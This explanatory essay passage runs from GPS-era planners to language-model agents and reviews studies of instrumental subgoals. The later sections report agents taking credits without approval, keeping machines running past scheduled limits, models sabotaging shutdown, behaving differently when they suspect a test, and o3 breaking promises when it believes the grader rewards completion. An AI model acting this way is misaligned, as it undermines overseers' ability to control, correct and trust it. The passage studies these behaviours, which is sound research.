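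The notes also describe a fault called "leaping before you look". Told to jump off a cliff and land safely, the simple version jumps and only then finds that it has no operator for landing. This happens because it updates its only record of the world as it goes, and the remedy is to try actions on a copy first. (The original GPS didn't have this fault, because it kept its earlier expressions and could go back to them.) Trying actions in a model is a kind of foresight, and Sacerdoti treats it as a basic part of any planner, but it covers only the planner's own actions.

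According to Sacerdoti, the basic methods were especially inefficient when a task had several goals at once. They usually had no good basis for choosing which goal to begin with, so they often chose an order that couldn't work and then searched for a long time. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER dealt with this by first writing a plan as though the subgoals wouldn't interfere, and then fixing the places where they did. It kept track of how long each achieved subgoal had to stay true, and treated any step that undid one too early as a bug.

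Richard Waldinger and David Warren independently developed another approach, goal regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a goal to be true after it. A planner whose plan already includes buying the milk can use this to add the steps for the parcel at an earlier point, where they don't interfere with buying the milk.

Later planners recorded such dependencies as causal links. A causal link names a condition, the step that makes it true and the step that requires it. In the robot's plan, one link would record that charging makes "battery charged" true and that watering the plants requires it. Any other step that might drain the battery between charging and watering is called a threat, and the planner moves it before the charging or after the watering.

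A causal link is a maintenance goal, and in this example it protects the robot's own power supply. This is far from self-preservation, because the protection ends once the plants have been watered and the planner checks only for threats from steps in its own plan, which don't include the person walking towards the plug. If someone added "a person disconnects the battery" to the planner's model as a possible event, the same bookkeeping could flag it. The planner couldn't reschedule the person, though, so it would need an operator for stopping them. The main thing such a planner lacks is knowledge of the world outside its plan, which a designer could add without changing the basic method.

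### Learning as a subgoal

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected capable agents to improve their own abilities as a means to their goals. An early, related idea appeared within two years of the first GPS. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) considered how GPS might learn. Bitsavers lists the paper under July 1959, the month after the Paris conference.

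GPS depended heavily on having good differences to look for when it compared objects. If the differences picked out the wrong features of a subject, the program worked on the wrong things. The proposal was to have GPS treat the choice of differences as another problem and find a set that suited the subject. GPS would then have used its ordinary methods to improve its own problem solving, as a means of solving its other problems. The convergence argument predicts this kind of self-improvement. But a person would still have had to set the learning problem, because GPS compared objects within a task, and a poor set of differences would have shown up only as a failure to solve that task.

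Much less of this was built than proposed. The Paris report only suggests that GPS could work out its own table of connections, which it calls a "narrow piece of learning" and a start. Newell's 1963 guide says GPS had been part of an investigation of learning, but people still supplied the differences and the table then, and also in Ernst and Newell's 1969 book.

Soar, the system of Newell's last decade, did learn from experience. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) trace its ancestry through GPS to the Logic Theorist and describe a more general source of subgoals than GPS had. Soar sets up a subgoal whenever it reaches an impasse, meaning that its immediate knowledge doesn't settle what to do next. Their example is the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. If Soar doesn't know which of three possible moves to choose, choosing becomes a subgoal.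 If it has chosen a move but doesn't know how to carry it out, carrying it out becomes one too.

So a Soar subgoal can be about the program's own decisions as well as about the task. This is a small step towards a model of the agent itself, because Soar has to represent that it is stuck. But it doesn't have to represent the computer it runs on, or the people who could turn that computer off. If the robot ran on Soar, had a full battery and knew how to water plants, it would reach no impasse and would do nothing about the person at the plug, just like GPS.

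When Soar resolves an impasse, it stores the result as a new rule so it can avoid the same impasse next time. Laird and colleagues call this chunking, and report that it worked on every task Soar performed and that what Soar learned on one task could help with related ones. Chunking is self-improvement, but it is a fixed part of the system that operates whatever the goal is, not a step Soar selects as a means to a goal. In that respect the 1959 proposal was closer to what Omohundro later described, since GPS would have worked on its differences the same way as on any other problem.

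Laird and colleagues also list what Soar still lacked in 1987, including deliberate planning and interaction with an external environment. The robot would need both capabilities to protect its plug.

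## Do today's AI agents form subgoals as the General Problem Solver did?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model reads the request and the current state, often writes a plan or a task list, takes an action, and checks the result. It repeats this loop until it judges the task complete.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent tries to run the test, finds that a software library is missing, and installs it. Then it runs the test, reads the error and corrects the program. The library plays the same role as the car battery in the nursery-school errand, because the agent installs it only to run the test.

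Most parts of GPS have some counterpart in this loop.

| Part | In GPS | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A target object in a fixed notation | A request in ordinary language |
| Differences | A list for each subject, with a routine for detecting them | The model's own reading of what remains to be done |
| Operators | A list of rules | Tools, and whatever the model can write with them |
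| Preconditions | The form each rule requires | Instructions, error messages and what the model has learned |
| Table of connections | A grid that people filled in | Learned associations in the model's weights |
| Ranking by difficulty | An ordered list | No separate part |
| Goal tree | A structure in memory | A written plan, if the model writes one |

Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, reproduce part of GPS's flow chart and remark on how different the approach is from today's machine learning. The biggest difference is where the knowledge comes from. Nobody has to tell today's agent that it can fix a missing library by installing it, because the model learned such connections in training. This saves most of the work that people had to do before GPS could start on a new subject. But GPS could apply a rule only to an expression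 that fitted it, whereas a language model can propose an impossible action.

For this reason, some designers still list each operator's preconditions and effects, as STRIPS did. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of this kind that calls on a language model only when a conventional planner runs out of time on part of a problem. The model helped more when it used knowledge of the particular domain to predict an intermediate state than when it used general knowledge to pick the next action. The predicted state is a subgoal, and the planner works out how to reach it.

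Other systems leave more to the language model. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the task and the current page to write subgoals for an agent that works on websites. The output can look very like a GPS goal tree, but this is weak evidence of a similar process, because language models are trained on many plans and can write one without comparing the current state with the goal.

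### Telling models to use means-ends analysis

Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, tested the effect of prompting LLMs to follow the GPS method on 189 problems about mixing liquids. In an easy problem, three vessels each hold 10 litres of a different pure liquid, and the goal is 5 litres of a 40/40/20 mixture in a fourth. The solution is to pour in 2 litres, 2 litres and 1 litre. In harder problems, the vessels hold mixtures that share ingredients, so each pour changes several amounts at once. In 53 problems, the liquids must also pass through intermediate vessels.

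The prompt tells the model to:

1. list the differences between the current state and the goal
2. choose one difference and an action that would reduce it
3. if the action isn't ready, make whatever blocks it a subgoal and solve that
4. take the action, write out the full new state, and start again

In GPS, an unmet precondition may block an action. Li and Kingsford extend the method to actions blocked by an unknown amount. For example, if the target needs 2 litres of a liquid and the source is pure, the model works out that it must pour 2 litres, and only then commits to pouring.

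They compared this prompt with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with AoT+, a rival prompt that encourages the model to explore different paths and backtrack. Each of seven models tried each problem three times with each prompt. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Step by step | AoT+ | Means-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 71.6 | 82.0 |
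| GPT-5.4 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 26.3 | 23.8 | 30.5 |

The method helped most when the model was strong and ordinary prompting did badly. On the problems with intermediate vessels, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. Llama's stayed at 15.1% on the same problems, so the method didn't make up for weak algebra.

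A typical attempt with the means-ends prompt used 1.8 to 3.8 times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) as one with step-by-step prompting, counting both prompt and answer. Li and Kingsford therefore checked whether allowing more step-by-step attempts would do as well. With three such attempts at each problem, Claude solved 86.8% of the problems at least once, compared with 94.5% for single attempts with the means-ends prompt. Four of the seven models showed this pattern, but GPT-5.4 did better with three step-by-step attempts.

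Li and Kingsford also removed parts of the prompt. Without the instructions for tracking the state, Claude's success rate fell to 90.5% and Gemini's to 76.0%. Without the instructions for recursive subgoals, the rates fell to 91.0% and 75.1%. So Claude kept most of its improvement without the part most characteristic of GPS, perhaps because careful bookkeeping and algebra were enough for many problems. Removing the recursive instructions had a larger effect on Gemini in the problems with intermediate vessels, where its success rate fell from 50.9% to 28.9%.

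The experiment shows that means-ends analysis helps when a prompt imposes it, but not that models use the method unprompted. The models listed differences because they were prompted to, and Li and Kingsford had switched off the models' thinking mode so that their usual reasoning wouldn't override the prompts. Some failures under the other two prompts suggest that the models were not reliably comparing the state with the goal. In one, the model poured from a vessel it had already emptied. In another, it guessed an amount, overshot, and tried to undo the mistake by pouring some of the mixture back.

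### Looking for plans inside the networks

Researchers can also look for plans in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plan information that a researcher can detect from plan information that affects the output. Researchers usually test for an effect by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Some of the best evidence comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's activations where it would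 step and which way it would push each box. When drawn on the board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they improve if the agent has extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans by changing the agent's activations. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to steer the agent away from the short one. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

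Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of what GPS would have been given as operators. When a planned route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route replace it. The network also extends routes backward from a target, which resembles how GPS handled preconditions. A box can reach the target only from a neighbouring square, so it must first get to that square.

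The evidence on language models is more mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is…", where the choice of "a" or "an" depends on the coming word "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. In rhyming verse, even the large models kept track of the rhyme but did not plan backward from it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B on a navigation task. A classifier could predict the model's next move from its activations 66% of the time, but it could predict all of the next five moves only 7% of the time, which is well above chance but suggests a rough plan at best.

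*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to GPS's comparison of the present object with the target. The researchers gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four subtasks to program in order. They could identify the next subtask about 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began it, from 122 of the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position. When they copied this signal into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same subtask in that language.

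GPS kept its tree of goals in memory. A language model of this type can pass a goal from token to token only a limited number of times, because each pass uses up one of its layers, and this model has 64. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps re-reading the task, compares it with the code written so far, and does what remains.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by changing the model's record of its progress. Suppose the list is A, B, D and only A is finished. The model would normally do B next. They replaced part of the selected heads' activity with activity from a run in which both A and B were finished. The model then skipped B and did D in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% when they did the same to random heads. This result supports the proposal, but they acknowledge that the proposal leaves much unexplained.

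The experiment also doesn't test the most distinctive part of GPS, which is turning an unmet precondition into a new subgoal. The subtasks were already in the prompt, so the model only had to find the next unfinished one. Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet an obstacle.

### Testing for convergent subgoals

Installing a missing library is a subgoal that serves one task, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with subgoals that would serve almost any task. Several groups have tested language models for subgoals of this broader kind.

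Yufei He and colleagues published one such test in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It has 76 tasks in six groups, including evading shutdown, running copies of itself and strategically appearing aligned. The model being tested reads a scenario and writes a response, and another model scores it for signs of instrumental convergence.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the test on 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The share of responses counted as convergent was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the first and last of these stages.

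The scores measure what a model writes when a scenario invites it to scheme. One task is to describe how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that lists such steps is following the prompt. The scoring is also uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues used a second AI judge, it agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, though on 88% at the end of training.

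*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do with real tools in a simulated workplace. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is short. The agent can adjust the service and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. Other tasks let the agent keep a machine running past its scheduled end.

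Ten models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The 5.1% includes runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it doesn't measure how often the models broke the rules.

When a rule clearly prohibited the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Agents took the shortcut more often when the rules allowed it, but hardly ever when it did not help with the task.

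Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and confirmed 83 cases in which the shortcut served the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first. GPS similarly tried the next relevant operator when one failed, but it had no rules about which operators it was allowed to use. In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent had opened a document setting out the limits before it took the shortcut.

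These are instrumental subgoals in a narrow sense. The agents took resources or kept machines running when the task required it, and mostly didn't take a shortcut that was no use. The GPS-like robot similarly stops at 3 coins when milk costs 3. The tasks were short, so they gave agents little reason to build up resources for later.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

An agent may cross a limit because it misunderstood the instructions. Earlier studies reported high rates of models sabotaging a shutdown during simple maths tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. In their own test, making the rule vague raised the rate of shortcuts by 4.8 percentage points. Blocking the official procedure raised it by 15.7 points even though the rule was clear, so ambiguity explains only part of the behaviour.

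Another possibility is that models imitate stories in which AI systems scheme. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The research page *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* reports that, on He and colleagues' test, phrases encouraging long-term thinking had opposite effects on one Gemini model depending on the surrounding prompt. A stable goal should be less sensitive to wording. But a model imitating such stories might be expected to misbehave more when the stakes are existential, and in the workplace tasks existential stakes made almost no difference, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues can't rule out role-play.

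Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In the workplace tasks, 11 transcripts contained clear signs that the agent suspected a test, and in 10 of those it took no shortcut. Anthropic raises this problem when discussing how much can be learned from an audit transcript about risk in real use. It also advises caution about its audits' failure rates, because its researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures and often tailored them to particular models.

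The best-supported alternative is that training rewards habits that look like instrumental reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 depended on the model's beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The study used versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

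They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

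Breaking the promise was equally useful for the task in both cases, so usefulness alone can't explain the gap, which depended on what the model expected to score well. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know why the model cares about the score. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. In the second case, seeking approval would itself be an instrumental subgoal.

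Reward-seeking also suggests how convergent behaviour could arise without an agent reasoning its way to it. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences scores well in many different training environments. The GPS-like robot worked on one errand at a time, but reinforcement learning covers many tasks and can strengthen any behaviour that helps with most of them.

What training strengthens depends on the tasks. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that solving a maths or coding problem gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. That may be why their model gave fewer convergent responses by the end of its training, although they didn't test this explanation.
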